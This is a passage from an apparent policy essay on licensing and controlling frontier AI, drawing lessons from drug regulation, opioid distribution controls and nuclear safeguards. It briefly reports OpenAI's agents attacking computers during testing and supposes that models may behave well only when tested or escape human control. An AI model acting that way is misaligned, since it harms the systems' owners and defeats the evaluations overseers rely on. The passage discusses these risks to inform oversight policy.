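Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would start in the middle of 2028. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would improve about fivefold in those 18 months. Some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own by the summer of 2027. If they are right, the government would have only the emergency halts, which would take effect almost immediately.

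The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to a training licence. It would pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), labs would then need the department's permission to work on advanced AI, and would have to give it access to their data centres and computer systems. The secretary could move the threshold for "advanced" as the technology changed, which would keep the definition current but give one official a great deal of discretion. Offenders could face prison and a ten-year ban from the industry. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though this might not be possible if people couldn't control it.

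None of these bills is close to becoming law. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft by Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block models and would override state laws. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

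The elections of November 2026 improved their chances. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need another 31 representatives and 11 senators. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, so any licensing law in the next two years will probably need either his consent or the support of a large group of Republicans.

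### The case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing in a 2023 essay called *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. At the time, OpenAI was publicly calling for licences for powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that a licence could not keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands for long, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, and because people who intend harm won't apply for one. They also argued that the rules would favour a few large companies, and that if thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw can expose them all. They preferred to keep development open and strengthen the defences that an attacker would have to get through.

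Their point about cost has held up. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they have become about 47 times more efficient (3^3.5) in the three and a half years since the essay. If GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, a developer today could match it with about 2 × 10^23. On MIRI's assumptions, sixteen H100s could do that in five months. So a licence meant to keep GPT-4's level of ability out of private hands would have failed by now, unless regulators had kept lowering the threshold or had also restricted research on algorithms.

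That failure would have done little harm, though, because GPT-4 turned out not to be a catastrophic weapon. Supporters of licensing can reply that they want to control the newest models, which only a handful of companies can build, and that a delay of even two or three years gives everyone else time to prepare. But if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, a licence only postpones the danger, and the dispute is over how much the extra time is worth.

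The June letter also answers part of the feasibility objection. The government stopped two frontier models within hours, without inspectors or a registry, because one company ran them on servers it controlled. A rule against releasing such models is enforceable against an American company that sells access to them. Enforcing it against a foreign developer, or someone who posts weights anonymously, would be much harder. Courts may also have to decide whether requiring a licence to publish weights violates free speech.

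The industry has shrunk to about five frontier labs even without licensing, but a licence could make the present leaders' position permanent, particularly if they help to write the standard. Dependence on a few suppliers is also risky. Axios reported that the sudden loss of the two models in the recall hurt the cyber capabilities of American allies. A law could reduce this harm by requiring notice before a recall, or by letting defenders keep access, as Lutnick eventually did.

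Stronger defences, which Narayanan and Kapoor propose as an alternative to licensing, can also work alongside it. Trump's order sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and early access during a delay before release lets the operators of power grids and banks look for weaknesses before attackers get the same tools.

Defences help less when the danger comes from a model's own behaviour inside the company that built it. That worry was mostly theoretical in 2023, but the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident made it practical. Better security would have protected the targets, but someone would still have had to decide whether OpenAI could keep running its agents, and at present OpenAI makes that decision itself.

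## What does the regulation of medicines show?

Until 1938, American drug companies decided for themselves whether a new medicine was safe enough to sell. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must now approve new medicines before they are sold, and some people want the same for AI. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of releasing frontier models after they've been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the blogger stephenvantran (2026). In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for a similar system (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*).

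FDA approval is a precedent for licensing AI models. A closer precedent for tracking AI chips is US regulation of opioids, stimulants and other medicines that people abuse. The government registers everyone who makes, ships, dispenses or prescribes these medicines.

### How the FDA got its veto

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but companies didn't have to show the government anything before selling them. To remove a drug from the market, officials had to prove that its label was false. From 1912, if the label promised a cure, they also had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, gives the example of Banbar, a diabetes remedy made from horsetail weed. The government showed the court the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury sided with the seller.

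A Senate bill to overhaul the law stalled in 1933. Four years later, the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts that the company had tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a relative of antifreeze, and it killed 107 people, many of them children. The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, so less than six gallons had caused all the deaths.

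Congress passed a new law the following year, and strengthened it in 1962 after another disaster.

| Law | What happens before sale | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Nothing | The government must prove that the label is false |
| 1938 | The company applies; if the FDA doesn't respond in time, it may sell | The company must show that the drug is safe |
| 1962 | The company applies and must wait for approval | The company must show that the drug is safe and that it works |

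The second disaster was thalidomide, a German sleeping pill that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who handled the American application, didn't trust the company's safety data and kept asking for more. The company gave up in late 1961, as Global Health NOW recounts. The 1938 law had given the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, so a less stubborn official might have let thalidomide through.

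*Certified Safe* notes that thalidomide also caused 17 abnormal births in the United States, partly because the company had already given tablets to American doctors for trials. A rule that applied only to sales did little to protect people who took the drug during testing, so the 1962 law also regulated trials and required participants' informed consent.

AI proposals differ in much the same ways. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the burden of proof on the government, as the 1906 law did. In the treaty draft published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, silence counts as approval for medium-sized training runs, as it did for drugs under the 1938 law. The MONITOR Act follows the 1962 model, but only for release. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* says the main attraction of the FDA model is that it makes companies vet their products before the public gets them.

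### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and its plan for human trials. The agency has 30 days to review the plan and can order the company to wait, though it rarely does. The trials then go through three phases, according to the FDA's *Step 3*. The table combines the agency's figures with success rates for 2014 to 2023 from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*.

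| Stage | People | Length | Share that succeed, FDA | Share that succeed, Norstella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safe doses and side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% | 47% |
| Phase 2: side effects and first signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% | 28% |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, rarer side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | 55% |
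| FDA decision | – | – | – | 92% |

The two sources disagree about individual phases but end up in nearly the same place. On Norstella's figures, the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 reaches the market is

0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 6.7%.

The FDA's figures give about 6% to 7% before the final decision. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) found in *Need for NAMs* that in every period since the 1960s, 80% to 91% of drugs entering human trials failed. Most of the failures had biological causes such as side effects or lack of benefit, although all the drugs had looked good enough in the laboratory to try on people. Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal experiments, but the failure rates agree with industry data.

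The trade association BIO (2021) put the average time from the start of Phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of developing 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median was $708 million, and a few extremely expensive drugs raised the mean to $1.31 billion. Direct spending on the median drug was $150 million, and most of the difference was the cost of other drugs that failed in development.

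These figures overstate the burden of regulation, since a responsible company would run many of the trials anyway. But the timetable alone rules out a direct copy for AI. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year for 10.5 years, the compute needed to match a given model would fall by a factor of

3^10.5 ≈ 100,000.

If an AI regulator took as long to approve a model as the FDA takes to approve a drug, almost anyone could build an equivalent model by the time it finished. The regulator would therefore have to decide in weeks or months, with much less evidence than the FDA gets.

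### Dangerous drugs approved, useful drugs delayed

Even with years of evidence, the FDA approves drugs that turn out to be more dangerous than it thought. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports on 222 drugs that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years, new safety problems emerged with 32% of them. Most of these problems led to warnings, and companies withdrew only three of the drugs.

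The main reason is the size of the trials. Most of the decisive ones enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 people will miss it entirely with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

For a side effect that affects one in 10,000 patients, the figure is 90%. Faster approval leaves even more to find out later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on the basis of signs such as shrinking tumours. The agency took safety action on 36 of them, typically after about two years. Early approval may still have been worth the risk for patients who would otherwise have died.

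The opposite mistake is harder to count, because nobody can identify the people a missing drug would have saved. One way to look for it is to ask how strict the agency should be. In a conventional trial, a drug that doesn't work has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the chance that would minimise the total harm from both kinds of mistake. It was 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. So the FDA's usual standard was much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

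Delays can also continue long after other countries have accepted a product. In June 2026, the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues for mandatory vetting of AI models but cites this case as a warning. Hiring more reviewers can speed up the review of an application, but it can't shorten a four-year trial. In 1992, Congress began charging drug companies fees, which paid for a 60% increase in review staff, and by 2002 the agency's target for reviewing an application was ten months.

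For AI, the same reasoning about total harm could justify delaying a useful model for a very small reduction in risk. Suppose that delaying a very useful model by a year costs 100,000 lives. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would be 80,000 times worse, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 80,000. No existing test can measure a risk that small. The regulator's decision would therefore depend heavily on what it believed about AI before testing, and people disagree far more about AI than about pancreatic cancer.

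### Where a model differs from a drug

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and his colleague Carson Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval work. The regulator can identify the product and its maker. It can see that a company is developing and testing the drug, and the tests measure known dangers.

Frontier AI meets one of these conditions well. The few frontier labs are easy to identify, and all of them will want approval for their next model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies behave well in front of the FDA because most of their profits come from new products, which need its approval. Frontier AI meets the other conditions less well.

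*Testing can do harm.* A Phase 1 trial puts at most about 100 people at risk, and a drug that fails usually harms no one afterward. But a model can attack computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents did, and a thief can steal the weights of a model that the regulator has rejected, so approval just before release would not protect against either danger.

*Recalls may not work.* The FDA's inspectors recovered about 98% of the poisonous medicine in 1937, which presumably saved many lives. Recovering 98% of the copies of a model's weights would achieve almost nothing, because anyone with one of the remaining copies could make more. This problem is worst for open-weight models, since a developer can quickly switch off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June.

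*A model has no single use.* The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, based on trials in people who have it. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other conditions, but the molecule stays the same. A general model can write poetry or malware. Its users can also retrain it or connect it to tools that make it more capable, and it is unclear how much they must change it before it counts as a new product.

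*The worst outcomes from AI have never happened.* Doctors know how drugs damage the liver, and can estimate how often a new drug will. Nobody has comparable statistics for AI systems escaping human control. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, explores only what the testers have thought of. Banks' stress tests had the same weakness before the 2008 financial crisis, when none assumed a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also learn to behave well when it is being tested.

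Rare failures are a particular problem with AI models. Patients react to a drug more or less independently, so a harm that affects one in 10,000 will injure a few people, and doctors can report it while most patients are still safe. But millions of copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy act against its users may make all of them do so at once. Monitoring after release, which catches many of the FDA's mistakes, might come too late.

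Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI may not exist yet. They think the biggest obstacles are perhaps the lack of good indicators for catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later. An AI regulator that approved models on the condition that developers do more research later could expect similar trouble.

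The FDA's record with medical AI is also discouraging. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that the agency had authorised nearly all of these devices without evidence on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. One reason is that a company can often get clearance by showing that its device resembles an older one. If a law let AI developers do the same, a developer could get each model approved by showing that it was only slightly more capable than the last, and the regulator might never examine the cumulative increase in capability.

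### The best reply from supporters

Supporters can answer the first objection by moving the approval earlier. *Certified Safe* borrows from the certification of aircraft, where the regulator is involved throughout the design. Its proposed process has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, estimates how its abilities will grow and shows that its security is good enough. Training can't start without permission.
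2. During training, the regulator monitors the model's progress and writes a list of requirements for release.
3. The developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
5. If the model passes, the regulator sets conditions for its use and for continued security.

This deals with theft and with accidents during development much better than a single decision before release does, but it doesn't solve the lack of good tests. According to *Certified Safe*, nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments to test them.

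The aircraft record it cites is impressive, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024. But that count excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators had certified after leaving much of the work to Boeing. The count also ends before the January 2025 collision over Washington, D.C., that killed 67 people.

The best reply to the problem of missing tests comes from the FDA's history. When the agency got its veto in 1938, researchers were still working out how to run a controlled trial. Companies had little reason to pay for better science until they needed it to sell their products. Regulators and researchers then improved the methods together over several decades. Supporters of an "FDA for AI" can argue that the veto should come before good tests, because a company that can't release its model without convincing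 evidence will work hard to produce some. European drug regulators were once laxer than the FDA and later became as strict or stricter, so American AI rules might also spread.

This is a strong argument for starting early, but it took 56 years and two disasters to get from the first drug law to the modern one. Carpenter and Ezell, who favour learning by experiment, warn that it may be impossible to recover from the most severe AI risks. Passing the easy parts first is also dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that ways to measure loss of control don't exist yet. If Congress overrides state AI laws before anyone develops these measures, there could be a period with no working rules.

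Until the tests improve, an honest regulator would have to either approve models it doesn't understand or refuse nearly everything above some level of ability. People who expect a catastrophe would want it to refuse. In practice this would be close to MIRI's halt, except that a developer could end it by producing good enough evidence.

Critics doubt that the regulator would be impartial. The Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI approval agency to punish companies that the government dislikes. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that requiring approval for tools that produce speech looks like unconstitutional censorship, and favours voluntary testing and early access for cybersecurity defenders. But Lutnick's letter to Anthropic prompted the same worry without any such agency, and Cato Institute commentary on the letter also objects to the lack of a clear public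 standard. Sexton makes this the main argument for a statute. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would at least make favouritism easier to prove.

### The closed chain for controlled drugs

The FDA decides whether a medicine may go on sale, but it doesn't track each packet. For drugs that people abuse, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 adds a second system, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) runs. Every company or person who handles these drugs legally has to register, except patients and a few others such as delivery firms. About two million are registered, most of them doctors and other prescribers.

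Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this system with Plan A's rules for chips, as part of a wider defence of those rules. The parallel is fairly close:

| Controlled drugs | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers register, and the DEA sets a yearly production quota for the most tightly controlled medicines | Governments register chip factories and could limit their output |
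| Distributors report sales of the riskiest drugs and must flag suspicious orders | Owners need permission to resell chips |
| Pharmacies keep records, lock up their stock and admit inspectors | Data centres do the same |
| A doctor decides whether a patient has a legitimate need | A regulator decides whether a developer may train a model |

The direct financial cost of the drug rules is low. A month's supply of Xanax, an anxiety drug, costs about $14. But the rules also burden patients and doctors with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. According to Astral Codex Ten, chips would probably be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and the companies are bigger. Chips are also easier to track, since an inspector can return a year later to check that a chip is still there, while pills look alike and are gone once swallowed.

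### What the chain failed to stop

The opioid crisis is a warning about the limits of registration. From 2006 to 2012, companies shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States, or about 36 per person each year. One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years. Registered companies made and shipped these pills, registered pharmacies sold them, and the DEA's own database recorded the shipments.

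The quotas didn't help either. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA had raised the quota for oxycodone by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013, while deaths from opioids were rising. It didn't cut the quota substantially until 2017. Congress had meanwhile made enforcement harder with a 2016 law that drug distributors had lobbied for. It let the DEA suspend a company at once only if there was a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat. The agency's chief administrative law judge later argued that the law made such suspensions almost impossible. The similar test in Anthropic's draft bill could have the same weakness.

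A chip registry might record a dangerous build-up without anyone stopping it. Somebody has to look at the records, decide that an order is suspicious and be willing to confront a powerful company. The DEA had to pick out bad customers among two million registrants, whereas a chip regulator would deal mainly with a few large buyers. But those buyers would be some of the richest companies in the world, and officials who wanted their country to lead in AI might not want to refuse them.

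Small leaks also matter more with chips than with medicines. The harm from missing opioid pills is roughly proportional to the number missing. But if 1% of four million H100s went missing and ended up in one place, whoever held those 40,000 chips could break MIRI's training limit within hours, though breaking Aguirre's would take most of a year.

When doctors and officials finally restricted prescriptions, many users turned to heroin and then to illegally made fentanyl. By 2022, opioids were involved in more than 80,000 deaths a year in the United States, mostly because of illegal fentanyl. Chip controls have a much better chance of working in one respect, because criminals can make fentanyl in a simple laboratory but can't make advanced AI chips. But fentanyl is about 50 times as strong as heroin, so a smuggler can supply the same number of users with a far smaller package. Better algorithms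 would similarly make each smuggled chip more useful.

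## What does arms control show?

Medicines regulators deal with companies inside one country, and can fine them or take their products off the market. A total-control regime for AI would also have to bind other governments. The closest precedents are the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, beginning with an American law that was stricter than any AI bill now before Congress.

### When the government owned all the plutonium

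A year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the federal government the only legal owner of plutonium and enriched uranium in the United States. These are the main fissile materials, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Previous owners received compensation and might get permission to keep using what they had. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held title to the material and owned the plants that made it.

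The rules were looser for things further removed from a bomb:

| What | Rule in 1946 |
|---|---|
| Fissile material | The government owns it and decides who may use it |
| Plants that make it | The government owns them, except research plants too small to make a bomb's worth in a reasonable time |
| Mined uranium and thorium | Private owners may hold it, but need a licence to transfer more than trivial amounts |
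| Devices that use atomic energy | The maker or user needs a licence, which the commission can issue only after reporting to Congress and waiting 90 days |
| Research | Mostly no licence, and the government helps to pay for it |

The exception for small research plants has the same rationale as MIRI's exemption for clusters of up to sixteen H100s, which is that the owner of a small facility would need a long time to make anything dangerous. The law also required the commission to refuse licences that would help a company build a monopoly. A similar rule is one answer to the worry that AI licences would entrench today's leading labs.

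The rules on information were more unusual. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided the data was safe to publish. A physicist's idea could therefore be secret from the moment it was conceived, even if the physicist had never worked for the government. Lawyers call this "born secret". Inventors had 60 days to report anything useful for making bombs or fissile material, and could not patent it for those purposes. Someone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty if the jury recommended it.

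Despite this secrecy, the American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early nuclear diplomacy written for AI policymakers, describes two of the leaks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, passed information to Moscow. The American government also published a semi-technical account of the project a few days after Hiroshima, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Courts have done little to test the born-secret rule. In 1979, the government won an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

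Congress relaxed the system in two steps. The 1954 reform let companies own reactors under licence, while the government kept ownership of the fuel. Electricity companies had complained that they couldn't develop reactors without access to the data, but the main reason for the reform, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), was fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power. Having to both promote and police the industry gradually damaged the commission's credibility on safety. It soon approved an experimental reactor on Lake Erie despite its own safety advisers' reservations. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

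Congress took the second step in 1964, when it allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called mandatory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Section 20 of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) preserved the government's power to regulate the material.

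So a government can keep tight control of a dangerous material without owning it, which suggests total control of compute would not require nationalising Nvidia's customers. But the 1946 law was easier to pass because there was no civilian nuclear industry to take over. Commercial demand and fear of foreign rivals loosened it within eight years, and both pressures are already much stronger in AI.

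### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946, the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Its expert advisers, led by David Lilienthal, included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They first tried to design an inspection system for national nuclear programmes, but decided that it couldn't work.

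*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, raises objections to relying on inspection that will be familiar to anyone who has thought about inspecting data centres. Peaceful and military nuclear work are nearly identical for much of the process, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. Guarding one enrichment plant would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would pry into industrial secrets and question people of every rank. Good scientists wouldn't want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and be unable to look for processes they had never heard of.

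The advisers therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run every dangerous plant, and do its own advanced research. Countries could still carry out safer activities under licence, such as running certain power reactors. This would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal, whatever the miner plans to do with the ore. MIRI's agreement similarly presumes that anyone training a large model without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

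The advisers also proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed, no country would start the next arms race far ahead of the others.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, and Baruch insisted on changing it. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the United Nations that punishment for violators must be certain and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He thought speed was essential, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a very different plan.

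| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | An international authority and a survey of the world's uranium | A ban on atomic weapons |
| Existing American bombs | The US gives them up once controls are working | The US destroys them within three months |
| Who punishes violators | The international community, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Does not protect violators | Remains |

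On 31 December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was "a dead letter by early 1947" because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

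### Why the talks failed

The order of the steps was a serious problem. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States gave up anything. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that inspectors would choose targets for American bombers. The United States was bringing its soldiers home from Europe and saw the bomb as its protection against the much larger Soviet army.

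Probably neither side would have accepted any workable deal. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy alone would probably not have rescued the talks, and they warn against reading too much into a single case.

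Baruch's fight over the veto probably made little difference. Critics pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the result of a UN vote. The same would be true of an AI agreement between the United States and China, because a vote could not force either country to comply.

MIRI's agreement avoids the worst feature of the Baruch Plan's sequencing. Both countries would register their chips by the same deadline, and neither would have to give up its existing models. But China would still have to reveal how many chips it has, including smuggled ones, to a rival with more computing power. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States would resume the race with better information and more hardware. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for some compensation, comparable to the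 balance of atomic plants between countries that the American plan of 1946 promised.

People who have studied the episode with AI in mind draw different lessons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but notes that the same rivals later agreed to limit their arsenals in the SALT talks. Such limits can be quite specific, as in the 1991 START treaty, which allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers.

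### How nuclear safeguards work

The partial approach began in 1957 with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 parties, followed in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to build any and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

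The routine checks work like this:

1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its plants. Inspectors visit to confirm that the buildings match the designs.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of the material that enters, leaves and stays, and measures its whole stock about once a year.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what is there. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
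4. Between visits, cameras watch the places where someone could remove material, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.
5. If the government can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

The agency plans its inspections around two numbers. The first is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone could make one bomb, allowing for waste. The second is the time it would take to turn that material into bomb parts.

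| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | Within 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | Within 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | Within 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | Within 1 year |

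Critics think some of these quantities are too generous. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

The accounting itself is simple subtraction:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With sealed fuel rods, the answer should be exactly zero. With liquids and powders it never is, because every measurement has some error. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel might handle 8,000 kg a year. If its measurements are off by 1%, then

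8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

could be missing without showing up in the accounts, enough for ten bombs. This is why inspectors also need cameras and seals. In one Japanese fuel plant, about 70 kg of plutonium gradually built up inside the equipment before the problem became public in 1994. Nobody had stolen it, but accounting alone could not have proved that.

Inspectors of data centres would face the same problem on a larger scale. A 1% error in a month's accounts for 100,000 H100s could hide a training run more than twice the size of MIRI's limit. Inspectors would also have much less warning, because those chips could reach the limit in about three hours, so a monthly visit would be nearly useless. The same chips would take about four months to reach Aguirre's cap, so a schedule much like the IAEA's could work.

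### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT early, and inspectors visited its declared material about twice a year without finding any violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, new inspection teams discovered that Iraq had spent billions of dollars on a secret bomb programme employing thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research complex that IAEA inspectors had been visiting, but those inspectors had looked only at the buildings and material that Iraq had declared.

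One of Iraq's methods was to separate uranium with giant electromagnets, as the United States had done during the Second World War. Western experts had not expected anyone to try this because they considered it hopelessly inefficient. The inspectors were caught out by one of the oldest methods, rather than by the latest ones that Acheson's advisers had worried inspectors wouldn't know. An AI inspectorate could make a similar mistake if it searched only for the kind of data centre that a company would build, because a government that doesn't care about cost can use old chips, slow connections and wasteful algorithms.

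Iraq also planned to cheat with the material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to take highly enriched uranium out of its inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb within months. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Inspections were about six months apart, so Iraq might otherwise have had a weapon, or at least the material for one, before anyone noticed.

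The agency responded by looking for activities that governments had not declared. Its inspectors began wiping surfaces and testing the cloths for microscopic particles, which can reveal what kind of uranium or plutonium someone has handled in a building, sometimes years earlier. From 1997, countries could also sign an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare much more, including their uranium mines and their manufacture of enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. Inspectors also use satellite images and tips from intelligence agencies. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so the governments that most need watching can decline.

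### How North Korea left

The new methods exposed a false claim by North Korea, which joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It said it had separated plutonium only once, in a tiny amount, but the inspectors' samples showed it had done so several times. When the inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

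A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's declared plutonium programme for eight years. After the deal broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The treaty allows any member to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A country can therefore build up its civilian nuclear industry as a member, then leave and use the expertise and equipment for weapons.

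In this case, detection worked but enforcement failed. About fourteen years passed between the first clear evidence of cheating and the first test, while other governments negotiated, paid and threatened. A country that left an AI agreement might already have large data centres full of working chips, and could train a forbidden model in hours or weeks, so a three-month notice period would be far too long. The right to withdraw would be tolerable only if other countries could disable or remove the hardware before that country used it.

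### Chemical weapons and civilian industry

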